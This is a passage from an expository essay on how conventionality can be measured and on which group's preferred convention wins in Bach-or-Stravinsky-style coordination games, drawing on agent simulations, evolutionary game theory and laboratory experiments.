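- It must stay the same if another agent joins and only free-rides. An agent that eats berries but never plants any leaves the colours as they were, whereas it would change a tally of berries eaten.
- Each group's objective must give one outcome a share of 1 and the others 0, and different equilibria must pick out different outcomes. A map planted entirely in red does this for the agents who like red best.

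The observed distribution, Σ, is the signature averaged over all the states that the agents' behaviour produces. The baseline, Σ_TS, is the same average for agents who pursue only their own favourite, even when that leaves them worse off. To predict the baseline, Köster and colleagues assume *equipotency*, which means that all agents are equally able to bring about what they want. Each colour's share in the baseline is then the share of agents who like it best. The degree of conventionality is C = M(Σ_TS, Σ), where M can be any metric for comparing two distributions.

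One of their populations has 11 agents who prefer red and groups of 5, 4 and 4 who each prefer another colour. Nobody prefers the fifth colour, so the baseline is (0.458, 0.208, 0.167, 0.167, 0). Total variation distance is a convenient metric. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the smallest share of berries that would have to change colour to turn one distribution into the other. If the whole map is red, the differences are 0.542, 0.208, 0.167, 0.167 and 0, so C is about 0.54. This is also the share of agents who prefer another colour, 13 out of 24.

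The agents rarely get that far, because they tend to stop planting once one colour covers about 58 per cent of the map. If red has 58 per cent and the other colours split the rest evenly, C is about 0.23. At the start of an episode, before any planting, each colour has 20 per cent and C is about 0.27. An untouched map therefore scores as more conventional than one with partial agreement on red.

Most of the 0.27 comes from the fifth colour, which still covers a fifth of the map, while the baseline assumes that single-minded agents would have replaced all of it. The first condition on signatures doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that agents *can* change the colours, and an untouched map still reflects whoever set it up. A different metric doesn't necessarily help either, since straight-line distance widens the gap, to 0.33 for the untouched map against 0.21 for partial agreement.

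Köster and colleagues might accept part of this result, since they count even the stable state in which no colour spreads far as a convention. But under their own informal test, a convention exists if agents pursue a different objective than their taste alone predicts. That test is hard to reconcile with this result, because no agent has pursued any objective on an untouched map.

### Adding entropy

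To compare versions of their simulation, Köster and colleagues plot the entropy of the berry colours, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each colour's share. Entropy measures how evenly the colours are spread. It is 0 bits if all berries are the same colour and 2.32 bits if five colours have equal shares. In their runs, entropy fell when agents could no longer temporarily knock each other out of the game, and when no agent had a favourite colour.

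Entropy ranks the untouched map and the partial convention correctly, but it fails in other cases. The table gives both measures for several possible maps. In the partial conventions, the remaining colours have equal shares.

| State of the map | Distance from taste baseline | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each colour in proportion to its supporters | 0 | 1.85 |
| Untouched start, 20% each | 0.27 | 2.32 |
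| 58% red | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| 58% in the favourite of a group of four | 0.52 | 1.82 |
| All red | 0.54 | 0 |
| All in the favourite of a group of four | 0.83 | 0 |
| All in the colour nobody prefers | 1 | 0 |

Entropy barely separates a map where every group follows its taste (1.85) from one that is 58 per cent red (1.82). It would also be 0 if all 24 agents preferred red and planted only red. Distance from the baseline depends heavily on who gives way. Partial agreement on a small group's favourite scores almost as high as complete agreement on red, because more agents are going against their taste. An observer should report both numbers, since entropy measures how concentrated behaviour is and distance from the baseline measures how far it departs from taste.

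Even the two together can mislead if equipotency fails. Suppose the red group plants about 1.6 times as fast as everyone else, and every agent plants only its own favourite. The map is then 58 per cent red, 0.12 from the baseline, although no agent has compromised.

A better solution is to track which colour each group plants, as Köster and colleagues also do. They find agents in smaller groups who start by planting their own colour and later switch to red. This switch is much more direct evidence of a convention than the colours on the map, because neither an untouched map nor a red group that plants quickly would produce it. The red group's own planting is still uninformative, because its members prefer red and would plant it with or without a convention. Beth's evenings at Bach are uninformative for the same reason.

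Averaging the episodes before comparing them with the taste baseline can also hide a convention. Suppose two groups of equal size turn the whole map red in one episode and blue in the next. The average map is half red and half blue, which matches the taste baseline, so C is 0 even though everyone agrees in every episode. Beth and Stan's coin toss would also score 0. Computing the distance for each episode and then averaging the distances fixes this and gives 0.5.

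### Who moves with whom

Another approach is to look for dependence between people's choices. With the coin toss, Beth and Stan each go to Bach half the time, and neither record looks unusual, but they always go to the same concert. Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, treats as the mark of conventionality this pattern in which the combination of choices is tightly constrained although each choice is only weakly constrained on its own.

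*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) contains a related test: where a convention exists, an observer can predict what a person will do from what the others are doing. But the prediction can also succeed because people have the same taste or respond to the same surroundings, so passing the test doesn't prove that there is a convention.

Gautheron tries to separate these explanations with data on physicists. In relativity, the metric tensor, which describes the geometry of space-time, can carry the signs (+, −, −, −) or (−, +, +, +). The choice does not affect any prediction, but physicists have never settled on one. Collaborators gain from using the same signs, but some problems are easier with one choice. The first, for example, makes it easier to calculate proper time, the time that a moving clock records. If two collaborators work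 in contexts that suit different choices, they are playing Bach or Stravinsky.

In single-author papers, physicists tend to use the same sign convention whatever research area they are writing for. An observer can therefore see their preferences, whereas the simulation's designers had to write them in. Gautheron finds that these preferences correlate, imperfectly, with those of co-authors. He then fits the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours and with any external field. Here the neighbours are a physicist's collaborators and the authors they cite, and the field represents influences from the wider culture. Both kinds of influence affect physicists' preferences. Imitation of peers explains how the preferences form slightly better than the two alternatives, but the difference is far from decisive.

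When co-authors disagree, the last author's preference prevails most often. Comparing the same physicists' solo and joint papers reveals this, because they need to coordinate with co-authors only on the joint ones. But a solo preference isn't necessarily a taste in Köster and colleagues' sense. A physicist may keep using one set of signs because they learned it from a supervisor, in which case the preference comes from earlier coordination.

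### How easily could it have been otherwise?

Conventionality can be a matter of degree in more than one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis allowed for degrees that depend on how far the members of a population satisfy the clauses of his definition. Other philosophers have instead graded his requirement of an alternative by how likely the alternative was.

In *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, Simons and Zollman (2019) keep Lewis's definition but argue that some of the conventions it covers are more natural than others. A convention is more natural if it brings better payoffs, is more likely to emerge, or is harder to dislodge. O’Connor (2020) illustrates these criteria in *Measuring Conventionality* with a game in which both players get 1 for matching on A and 50 for matching on B. If people imitate whoever is doing well, they end up at B from 98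 per cent of the possible starting mixtures. A population that has settled on A will leave it if as few as 3 per cent switch to B. B is therefore more natural by all three criteria, although A is still a coordination equilibrium.

O'Connor also uses entropy to measure the second criterion, the likelihood of emerging, but calculates it over the outcomes that *might have emerged* rather than the behaviour within one population. Two equally likely outcomes, such as driving on the left or the right, give 1 bit. Odds of 99 to 1 give 0.08 bits, and an outcome that was certain to emerge gives 0. The game with payoffs of 1 and 50 gives about 0.14 bits.

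An observer can also apply this measure to records of what different societies do, without knowing anyone's tastes. O'Connor uses a survey of 185 cultures to calculate how arbitrary it is which sex does a given job. Hunting large aquatic animals scores 0 because only men do it. Spinning, which is mostly women's work, scores 0.52, and making leather goods scores 0.99. The usual order of subject, verb and object scores 1.57 across 402 languages. It would score 2.59 if the six possible orders were equally common, but two of them account for 87 per cent of the languages.

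These figures are based on treating societies as independent cases, which they aren't. Languages inherit word order from their ancestors, so some of the regularity may reflect shared history. O'Connor points this out and suggests comparing the data with a model of how the practice might evolve without contact between societies. The probabilities would then come from the model, whose assumptions may also be wrong.

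The clearest behavioural sign of a convention is low entropy within each population combined with high entropy across populations. The near-uniformity within each population suggests that people have converged, and the variety between populations suggests that they could have converged on something else.

O'Connor's measure and distance from taste can also give different results. If a population with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 turned the map red in every run, the distance would be 0.54 each time, but O'Connor's score would be 0 because the outcome never varied. Which result is better depends on which starting points belong in the comparison. Köster and colleagues found that agents left a map yellow if it was entirely yellow at the start, even if they all preferred red. Runs that begin with an even mixture of colours would not show this. O'Connor accepts that the score depends on how the researcher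 represents the situation, and recommends choosing a representation that suits the question. This is reasonable advice, but it means that the score can't be calculated from behaviour alone.

The measure also does not reflect conflict between the players' preferences. The two equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky are symmetrical, so they are equally likely to emerge from evenly spread starting points, and the score is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if each player's favourite outcome had a payoff of 10 for them instead of 2. Choosing whether to drive on the left or right gets the same score, though nobody need prefer either side.

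A high probability also does not show why an outcome is likely. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, separates the probability that a convention will emerge from features of the behaviour itself, such as good payoffs, stability and a fit with people's dispositions. Those features often raise the probability, but the two don't always go together. For example, if speakers need a word for a simple, common new thing and all the short words are taken, they will probably settle on a long one, although a short one would suit them better. Inferring their dispositions from the likely outcome would therefore give the wrong answer.

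### Testing the expectation

A group's history can also be evidence of a convention. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines conventions as patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. By this definition, a pattern can be a convention even if everyone happens to like it, but no measure of how far behaviour departs from people's tastes would detect it. An observer would have to find similar people with a different past, or check whether the pattern persists when people see others behaving differently.

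The survival of a pattern doesn't by itself show that the pattern is a convention. Agents who all prefer red leave the yellow map yellow, so the past clearly matters, but each agent may simply find replanting a poor use of time. To show that an agent follows a precedent, one would have to vary what the other agents do and see whether that agent responds.

The same applies to people. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* sorts practices by whether the preferences behind them are conditional, using the example of a father deciding about his daughter's marriage. Two fathers can make the same choice, but only a father with a conditional preference would have a reason to follow the neighbours if they visibly changed their ways. Even this test requires some knowledge of whose behaviour matters to him, because he may not care what people do in a faraway village.

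## Which group's preferred convention will win, according to theory?

Bach or Stravinsky is symmetrical, but most real conflicts over conventions are lopsided. One side may have more members, care more, adapt faster or have a better position in the network. Theorists have modelled each of these differences, and their models sometimes give conflicting predictions about which side a difference helps.

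### A majority and a minority

Suppose that 60 per cent of a large town belong to group A, who prefer Bach, and 40 per cent to group B, who prefer Stravinsky. Every evening, each person gets a random partner from the town, without knowing beforehand which group the partner belongs to. As before, each player gets a payoff of 2 for meeting at their favourite concert, 1 for meeting at the other, and 0 for a mismatch.

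| Outcome | An A gets | An A who switches alone gets | A B gets | A B who switches alone gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-A (everyone at Bach) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All-B (everyone at Stravinsky) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Split (each group at its favourite) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All three outcomes are strict equilibria, since switching alone always costs something. In the split, an A at Bach finds company on 60 per cent of evenings and gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while a B at Stravinsky gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A B who moved to Bach would find company more often but enjoy it less, and would get only 0.6. (The fourth possibility, with each group at the other's favourite, is not an equilibrium. An A would get 0.6 there and could get 0.8 by switching.)

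The As get 1.2 in the split and 1 at all-B, so they prefer the split. The Bs get 0.8 in the split and 1 at all-A, so they prefer all-A. Everyone is better off at all-A than in the split, but the Bs would have to move together to get there.

How strongly must a minority feel to hold out like this? Let *s* be its share of the population and *v* the value of meeting at its favourite, with the other concert still worth 1. A member who holds out gets *sv*, and one who gives in alone gets 1 − *s*. The split therefore lasts only if

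*v* > (1 − *s*)/*s*.

A minority of 40 per cent keeps its preferred convention if *v* is above 1.5, a minority of 25 per cent if *v* is above 3, and a minority of 10 per cent only if *v* is above 9. The corresponding condition for the majority always holds, because its members meet each other more often than they meet the minority.

Holding out is better for the minority as a whole only if *sv* is more than 1, the payoff from losing. This means *v* must be greater than 1/*s*, which is exactly 1 more than the threshold in the hold-out condition. For a minority of 40 per cent, the hold-out threshold is 1.5 and the threshold for the group to benefit is 2.5. If *v* is between the two, each member does better to hold out as long as the others do, but they would all do better by giving in together.

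The town is playing what Neary (2012), in *Competing conventions*, calls the Language Game. Lim and Neary (2016) tested the game in the laboratory in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. They describe it as richer than a large-scale Bach or Stravinsky because people also meet members of their own group. Those meetings allow the split to persist, because if As met only Bs, no meeting would succeed while each group kept to its favourite.

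### How rare mistakes select a convention

As with Beth and Stan, an A prefers Bach if more than a third of the town goes there, and a B only if more than two thirds do. If everyone responds to the previous evening's attendance, a town that starts with more than two thirds at Bach ends at all-A, and one that starts with less than a third ends at all-B. A town that starts in between ends at the split. The outcome therefore depends on the starting attendance, which the model does not determine.

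Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, found a way to predict which convention will win regardless of how play begins. In his model, now known as adaptive play, many people play the game over time. Each learns a little about what others did and chooses the best reply to it. People occasionally make mistakes, so no convention is permanent, because enough mistakes at about the same time will move the population to another one.

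Some conventions take more mistakes to overturn than others. If each person errs with a small probability *ε*, a change that takes ten simultaneous mistakes has a probability of roughly *ε*¹⁰, and one that takes five, roughly *ε*⁵. When *ε* is one in a thousand, the five-mistake change is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. As *ε* shrinks towards zero, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls *stochastically stable*.

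Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) reached a similar result in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, published in the same journal issue. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, play tends in the long run towards the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, whose action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. If the whole town preferred Bach, the risk-dominant equilibrium would be Bach, since it would take mistakes by two thirds of the town to dislodge that convention, but by only one third to dislodge Stravinsky. In a conflictual game, however, the better reply to such a partner is Bach for Beth and Stravinsky for Stan, so the criterion gives a different answer for each side.

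Neary's model applies the same method to two groups. The table shows how many people must err at once to move the 60/40 town from one equilibrium to another, if everybody responds simultaneously to the previous evening.

| From | To | Share of the town that must err |
|---|---|---|
| All-A | Split | 33% |
| All-B | Split | 33% |
| Split | All-A | 7% |
| Split | All-B | 27% |

From the split, where 60 per cent are already at Bach, a few Bs going there by mistake are enough to bring attendance above two thirds. Young's theorem uses such counts to predict where the town will spend most of its time. For each equilibrium, we count the fewest mistakes in total that a set of steps leading to it from the other two requires. All-A needs 33 + 7 = 40 per cent, all-B needs 33 + 27 = 60, and the split needs 33 + 33, or about 67 with rounding. All-A has the lowest total, so the town spends nearly all its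 time at Bach.

A minority can win if it values its favourite strongly enough. If the As still value Bach at 2, the Bs win once they value Stravinsky at more than about 3.3. At 4, for example, the total for all-B falls to 47 per cent and the total for all-A rises to 53. If both groups value their favourite at more than 4, however, the split has the lowest total, so neither group wins and the two continue to fail to coordinate almost every time they meet. A minority of 40 per cent will thus tolerate the split at a *v* of 1.5, but the split becomes the long-run prediction only at a much higher *v*.

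These counts apply when everyone responds at once. Suppose the Bs respond first. The town is at Bach, and slightly more than a third of the townspeople, all of them As, go to Stravinsky by mistake. The Bs follow them, leaving only about 27 per cent of the town at Bach, which is too few for the remaining As to stay, so everybody ends up at Stravinsky. This route lowers the total for all-B from 60 per cent to 40, level with all-A. If the As respond first, they return to Bach before the Bs can leave, and the majority keeps its advantage.

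The example agrees with Neary's finding that becoming relatively larger or quicker to adapt never hurts a group, though it may not help. But the outcome also depends heavily on the order in which people respond, which is hard to observe. Rozzi (2021), in *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, lets people respond at random times, so the Bs sometimes go first by chance. Rozzi's formula still selects Bach for this town, but it seems to leave out the shortcut. With the shortcut included, the two conventions tie, so whichever group had even slightly stronger preferences would win.

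The kind of mistakes people make matters at least as much. Lim and Neary cite a 1996 result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that any equilibrium can be the stable one under a suitable assumption about mistakes. The counts above treat every mistake as equally likely. If people make mistakes less often when they have more to lose, a B will stray from a Bach convention more readily than an A, because the B has less to lose. Or people may deviate on purpose, and only towards their own group's favourite, as in some models of revolt against unequal conventions. In that case the 60/40 town would end in the split and stay there, because everyone would already be at their favourite and have no reason to deviate.

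The long run can also be very long. If each person errs one evening in twenty, a town of 1,000 has about 50 mistakes on a typical evening and needs over 330 to leave Bach, which will take far longer than any town has existed. In large populations, the starting point may therefore matter more than stochastic stability, unless people interact in small circles where a few mistakes can change a neighbourhood's convention.

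### When people can recognise the other group

Rozzi also considers people who, unlike those discussed so far, can find out their partner's group and choose a concert accordingly. If finding out doesn't reduce their payoff, two members of the same group always end up at their favourite concert, and the only open question is what happens when an A meets a B.

If both groups' preferences are equally strong, the larger group's convention wins in these mixed meetings too. It would take errors by a third of the As, or 20 per cent of the town, to unsettle a convention of meeting at Bach, but only by a third of the Bs, or 13 per cent of the town, to unsettle one of meeting at Stravinsky. The minority's convention would win if the minority valued its favourite at more than 3.5.

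The losing Bs also have to know whom they are meeting each time, because they go to Bach with As and to Stravinsky with each other, whereas the As go to Bach with everybody. If finding out slightly lowers a player's payoff, only the losing group does it. If it lowers the payoff so much that nobody finds out, the game reverts to the one in which each player uses a single action with everybody, and a lasting split becomes possible again. In Rozzi's model, two groups fail to coordinate in the long run only if they can't easily recognise each other and either both have strong preferences or are similar in size.

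### The Red King effect

In Neary's model a group can't lose by adapting faster, but the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found in 2003 that a species can. When two species benefit from each other but prefer different equilibria, the one that evolves more slowly sometimes gets the equilibrium it prefers. They called this the Red King effect, after the Red Queen hypothesis, according to which fast evolution is an advantage. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, explains it with Schelling's example of two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer adapt, so the other has to swerve.

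In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) argued that the same thing can happen to human minorities. He used a simplified version of the Nash demand game, which works like the game in Binmore's experiment. Two people divide ten units, and each demands four, five or six. It is an equilibrium for both to demand five, or for one to demand six and the other four. People recognise the two groups and can make different demands of each. Within each group, strategies that do better than the group's average become more common, a process known as the *replicator dynamic*.

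Everyone mostly meets members of the majority. A minority member's success therefore depends heavily on how they treat the majority, and bad strategies for doing so die out fast. Majority members seldom meet the minority, so a poor strategy towards it does them little harm and lasts longer. The minority therefore adapts first, while the majority is still making demands more or less at random. Against an even mix of demands, asking for 4 always succeeds and brings 4, while asking for 5 brings 3.33 on average and asking for 6 brings 2. The minority learns to ask for 4, and the majority then slowly learns that it can ask for 6.

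The groups in Bruner's model differ only in size, and no agent is prejudiced. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60 per cent of the simulations ended in the equal division, and each group got the larger share in half of the rest. When the minority made up 1 per cent of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62 per cent of the simulations and the larger share in fewer than 7 per cent.

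In Bach or Stravinsky, the effect reverses. Bruner ran the same simulation with two groups who preferred different meeting places, and a minority of 5 per cent got its favourite in over 64 per cent of the runs. The minority still adapts first, but its best reply to an undecided majority is now its own favourite, which gives a payoff of 2 half of the time, while the other place gives 1 half of the time. Once the minority has settled on its favourite, the majority has to follow.

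Which group wins therefore depends on whether giving way is the best reply to people who haven't yet made up their minds. O'Connor describes a family of games that shows where the change happens. Two people can each insist or give way. If only one insists, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both give way, each gets *x*. Against somebody equally likely to do either, insisting brings 1 on average and giving way brings (1 + *x*)/2, so giving way is better only if *x* is more than 1. But when *x* is between 1 and 2, the game is Hawk-Dove. So, at least with two actions and evenly spread starting points, the Red King effect occurs in Hawk-Dove, while the conflictual coordination games closest to it favor the faster learner.

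With more than two actions, the conditions are less simple. O'Connor replaced the replicator dynamic with a small population of agents who remember their last few encounters with each group and choose the best reply to what they remember. In a three-demand game over ten units, the majority gained when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5. When it was 1 or 2, the minority gained, but only modestly, because most of those runs ended in an equal division. A low demand of 2 is safe but yields so little that the minority does better to try for 8. With nine possible demands, from one to nine units, the minority again gained slightly.

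Three additions turned the advantage back towards the majority:

- *Risk aversion.* If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a small but safe share becomes more attractive. With the utility function O'Connor uses for the nine-demand game, the best opening demand against random opponents falls from five units to three.
- *Suspicion of strangers.* Some agents make the high demand when they first meet the other group. With a majority of 90 per cent and a low demand of 3, raising the probability of this from 0 to 1 lifted the majority's chance of ending up with the larger share from 20 per cent to about 85.
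- *Older norms.* If some people arrive expecting the majority to get more, as might happen when a new group enters a workplace, the minority quickly learns to accept it.

All three change the behavior the minority encounters, or how it values the outcomes available to it, while it is learning fastest. A minority that faces an already aggressive majority learns to give way, even in games where it would otherwise have gained. In Bach or Stravinsky, too, if more than two thirds of the majority already insist on Bach, a B's best reply to them is Bach, so learning quickly does not help the minority.

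The minority's disadvantage also depends on how people learn. Bruner found none when the same fraction of each group switches to its best reply in every period, because both groups then adapt at the same rate. It does occur in O'Connor's model, where agents also choose best replies, because a minority agent fills its memory of the other group sooner. The disadvantage also requires people to recognise group membership reliably. With a minority of 25 per cent, errors above about 5 per cent removed it. Mixing mainly with one's own group doesn't remove it. If a minority of 20 per cent meets outsiders in 64 per cent of its encounters instead of 80, the majority's share of encounters with outsiders falls from 20 per cent to 16, so the minority still meets outsiders four times as often as the majority does.

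Rozzi's and Bruner's models predict opposite winners when members of two recognisable groups with equally strong preferences play Bach or Stravinsky with each other. In Rozzi's model, the majority wins because it would take more mistakes to dislodge its convention. The minority usually wins in Bruner's, because it settles on its favourite first. Rozzi's model describes a population after enough time has passed that its starting point no longer matters, while Bruner's describes one forming a convention from scratch. Bruner's is more relevant to a new convention in a large population, provided that people start out undecided. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) tested the Red King hypothesis in the laboratory in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*.

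### Who is connected to whom

Under random matching, every member of a group faces the same mix of people in the town. On a network, people care only about what their own contacts do, so the hold-out condition applies to each person separately, with *s* as the share of their contacts who keep to the minority's favourite. A minority of 10 per cent that values its favourite at 2 could never hold out under random matching. On a network, it can hold out if more than a third of each member's contacts belong to the group, but its members would have to give way if they were scattered among the majority.

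A central player can get its preferred convention even when outnumbered. Suppose that one B knows everybody, the others know only that B, and everyone plays Bach. If the B switches to Stravinsky and the others respond before it reconsiders, they all follow, however many As there are, and nobody then has a reason to switch back. If the B reconsiders first, it returns to Bach. The B therefore gets its preferred convention only if it adapts more slowly than the others.

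Having many contacts in the other group can therefore be a weakness. In O'Connor's work with Hannah Rubin on bargaining in networks, minority members have more links to outsiders on average, because fewer people share the links between the groups. They more often start with a reason to make the low demand, and end up with less. The model shows no matching advantage for minorities in the games where one might expect it, because the groups usually settle on an equal division in those games. Bruner also points to work by Young on institutional memory and by Edoardo Gallo on communication networks. In many bargaining situations, a party benefits from anything that makes it slower to respond.

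People on a network may settle on different actions even when their tastes are identical. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) gives a small example with four equilibria, two in which everyone acts alike and two in which players split between two actions. A lasting division therefore does not prove that preferences conflict. Goyal and Janssen (1997) consider communities with different conventions whose members can learn both, as bilingual people do. When people deal mostly with their neighbours, one convention prevails in both communities if learning both is easy or hard, but the two conventions coexist if it is moderately difficult. They also find that the importance of a community's relative size depends on who interacts with whom.

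On a network, even players who understand the game perfectly may also have no practical way to work out which equilibrium has the highest total payoff. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) prove in *Some coordination problems are harder than others* that finding this equilibrium in Neary's game on a network is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Finding the outcome with the highest total payoff is easy by comparison, but that outcome may not be an equilibrium, in which case some players would want to switch.

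### What stands out

All these models treat the options as differing only in their payoffs. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people coordinate largely by using things the payoffs leave out, such as names, places, precedents and a shared sense of the obvious. If one option stands out, each person may notice it, expect the others to have noticed it, and expect the others to expect the same of them. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*.

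When players prefer different outcomes, a focal point can favour one side without being fair or reflecting the players' merits. If every poster in town happens to print the Bach concert in larger type, Stan may go there because he expects Beth to take the hint and to expect the same of him. He would prefer a hint that pointed to Stravinsky, but there isn't one. If they could talk, he could object that the size of the type is irrelevant, but if they can't, acting on that objection would only make him miss her.

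As with an established convention, the losing side needs more confidence than the winning side that the other will conform, so a focal point has to be more convincing the more the players disagree. Someone who values their favourite at *v* will give way only if they think the probability that the other person will follow the focal point is greater than *v*/(1 + *v*). This threshold is 67 per cent when *v* is 2 and 91 per cent when it is 10.

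In the 60/40 town, a hint also needs to change fewer people's choices if it favours the majority. Without a hint, the town is in the split, with the As at Bach and the Bs at Stravinsky. If a hint points to Bach, slightly more than a sixth of the Bs have to switch before the rest have reason to follow. If it points to Stravinsky, more than four ninths of the As have to switch. Salience can still give a minority the convention it wants, but the hint must draw many people away from their favourite before they have seen anyone else go.

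The theory's weakness is that it doesn't predict what will stand out. Each group may find its own favourite the obvious choice, so that salience reinforces the split. An option can also stand out because the majority prefers it, and treating salience as a separate advantage would then count the majority's size twice. Deligkas and colleagues add that focal points require a set of candidates that everyone can identify. Players can identify two concert halls, but they may not be able to identify the many equilibria of a large network.

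## How do people coordinate when they want different outcomes?

In laboratory experiments, people often don't follow a hint that favours one side, although Schelling thought they would. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a label that stands out often helps two players choose the same option if they get equal payoffs from doing so. The label is much less effective if one player gets slightly more at one option and the other gets slightly more at the other.

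The *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* describes games in which the players' payoffs differed only slightly. In one game, people imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, both would get $100 for meeting at either building. In the unequal version, one player would get $100 for meeting at the Sears Tower and $110 at the AT&T Building, and the other player the reverse. These payoffs were hypothetical, but Crawford and colleagues also had students choose between X and Y for real money. If both players chose the same letter, each got $5 in the equal version, while in the unequal version one got $5 and the other $6.

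### Conflict or inequality?

Unequal payoffs could make coordination harder both because the players disagree about where to meet and because one of them gets less than the other wherever they meet. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, separated these effects by inventing a game with inequality but no disagreement. A couple has decided to eat pizza, and there are two pizzerias. The wife will enjoy her meal more than her husband will enjoy his at either one, but neither of them minds which one they go to.

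The experiment involved 200 students at the University of East Anglia. In each decision, two players saw two discs on a grid, and each claimed a disc without knowing the other's claim. If they claimed different discs, each received the value of their own disc, and if they claimed the same disc, neither received anything. They could also claim both discs or neither, but rarely did. In the Bach or Stravinsky version, one disc was worth more than the other, so each player wanted their partner to take the less valuable one. In some games, each player had one disc closer to their own side of the grid, which served as a hint that each should take the closer disc. The students made 26 decisions without learning any results and were paid for one of them.

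Isoni and colleagues then paired each student's choice with that of every possible partner. The table shows the share of these pairs that coordinated.

| Game | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 46% | 80% |
| Pizza night (inequality only) | 44% | 73% |
| Bach or Stravinsky (inequality and conflict) | 38% | 51% |

When players had a hint, inequality lowered coordination by 7 percentage points, and conflict lowered it by a further 22. Players evidently accept a smaller payoff than their partner's quite readily, even £4 against £17, as long as no other meeting place would have paid them more.

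Among players who claimed a single disc, 70 per cent followed the hint when it favoured their partner, but only 57 per cent did when it favoured them. Many favoured players therefore passed up the more valuable disc even though the hint pointed to it, so the 51 per cent cannot be blamed only on players who refused a hint that favoured their partner. The favoured players also took longer to decide, with a median of 7.9 seconds against 6.7.

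When the gap between the discs' values was larger, favoured players claimed the better disc more often, but disfavoured players left it to them less often. With discs worth £10 and £11, 44 per cent of favoured players claimed the better disc and 82 per cent of disfavoured players left it to them. With discs worth £4 and £17, the figures were 80 and 59 per cent. Without any hint, 21 per cent of players claimed the £11 disc and 73 per cent claimed the £17 disc.

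People therefore failed to coordinate for opposite reasons in the two cases. If 21 per cent insist on the better disc and 79 per cent give way, a random pair coordinates only about 33 per cent of the time (2 × 0.21 × 0.79), and most failures come from both players giving way. In the mixed equilibrium, 52 per cent would insist and half of the pairs would coordinate. With the £17 disc, pairs coordinate about 39 per cent of the time, and most failures come from both players insisting.

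Crawford and colleagues found similarly complicated effects of the size of the gap, and suggested *level-k* reasoning as an explanation. In this theory, a level-0 player follows some simple impulse, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose level-1 players expect 60 per cent of partners to grab the better disc. With discs of £10 and £11, they would average 0.4 × £11 = £4.40 by grabbing it and 0.6 × £10 = £6 by giving way, so they give way. With discs of £4 and £17, they would average £6.80 by grabbing and £2.40 by giving way, so they grab. A population of mostly level-1 players would therefore behave roughly as the students did.

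Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made people more likely to coordinate on a salient label when the payoffs were equal. When the payoffs were unequal, coordination stayed close to the level that both the mixed equilibrium and the level-k model predict, regardless of the stakes.

### One speaker or two

Players coordinate better when they can send messages before choosing. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that one-way messages worked best. One round of two-way messages overcame some of the coordination problems, but with more conflict than one-way messages, and three rounds worked better than one.

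Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because they do not bind anyone or directly affect the payoffs. If only Beth can speak, she says "Bach". Stan has no reason to doubt her, since she wants to go to Bach if he will be there, so his best reply is to join her. If both speak at once, Beth says "Bach" and Stan says "Stravinsky", and neither learns anything new, because they already knew each other's tastes.

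Suppose Beth and Stan each name a concert at the same time before choosing where to go. If they name the same one, they go there. Otherwise they play the mixed equilibrium of the original game, in which they meet 44 per cent of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium with announcements, each names their own favourite with probability 4/5. Their announcements then agree 32 per cent of the time, which raises the overall chance of meeting to 0.32 + 0.68 × 4/9, or about 62 per cent. A second round of announcements raises it to about 66 per cent and a third to just under 67. More rounds never raise it above two thirds, but if only one of them speaks and the other believes the announcement, they always meet.

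As Charness notes, a one-way signal should make coordination easy in Bach or Stravinsky, but the outcome depends on which player gets to send it. When the players coordinate this way, the one who doesn't send the signal gets their second choice. Choosing the sender at random would make the arrangement much like a coin toss.

Two-way communication can help more than one-way communication when players want the same outcome but worry about the risk. In a game with a safer option, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication In Coordination Games* (1989) that two-way communication always led to the equilibrium that was best for both players, while one-way communication did not. Stag hunters need to know that everyone will turn up, so each hunter's message provides useful reassurance. Beth and Stan need to choose between two acceptable plans, and a second message can reopen a choice that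 the first had settled.

A single speaker may have this advantage only when both players know what is at stake for each other. If they don't know, hearing from both could reveal which of them would mind less about missing their favourite. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*. Each player got 1 for meeting at their favourite option and either 0.65 or 0.9 for meeting at the other, and only that player knew which. The chance of 0.9 was 40 per cent. Before choosing, one or both players could report their value, truthfully or not.

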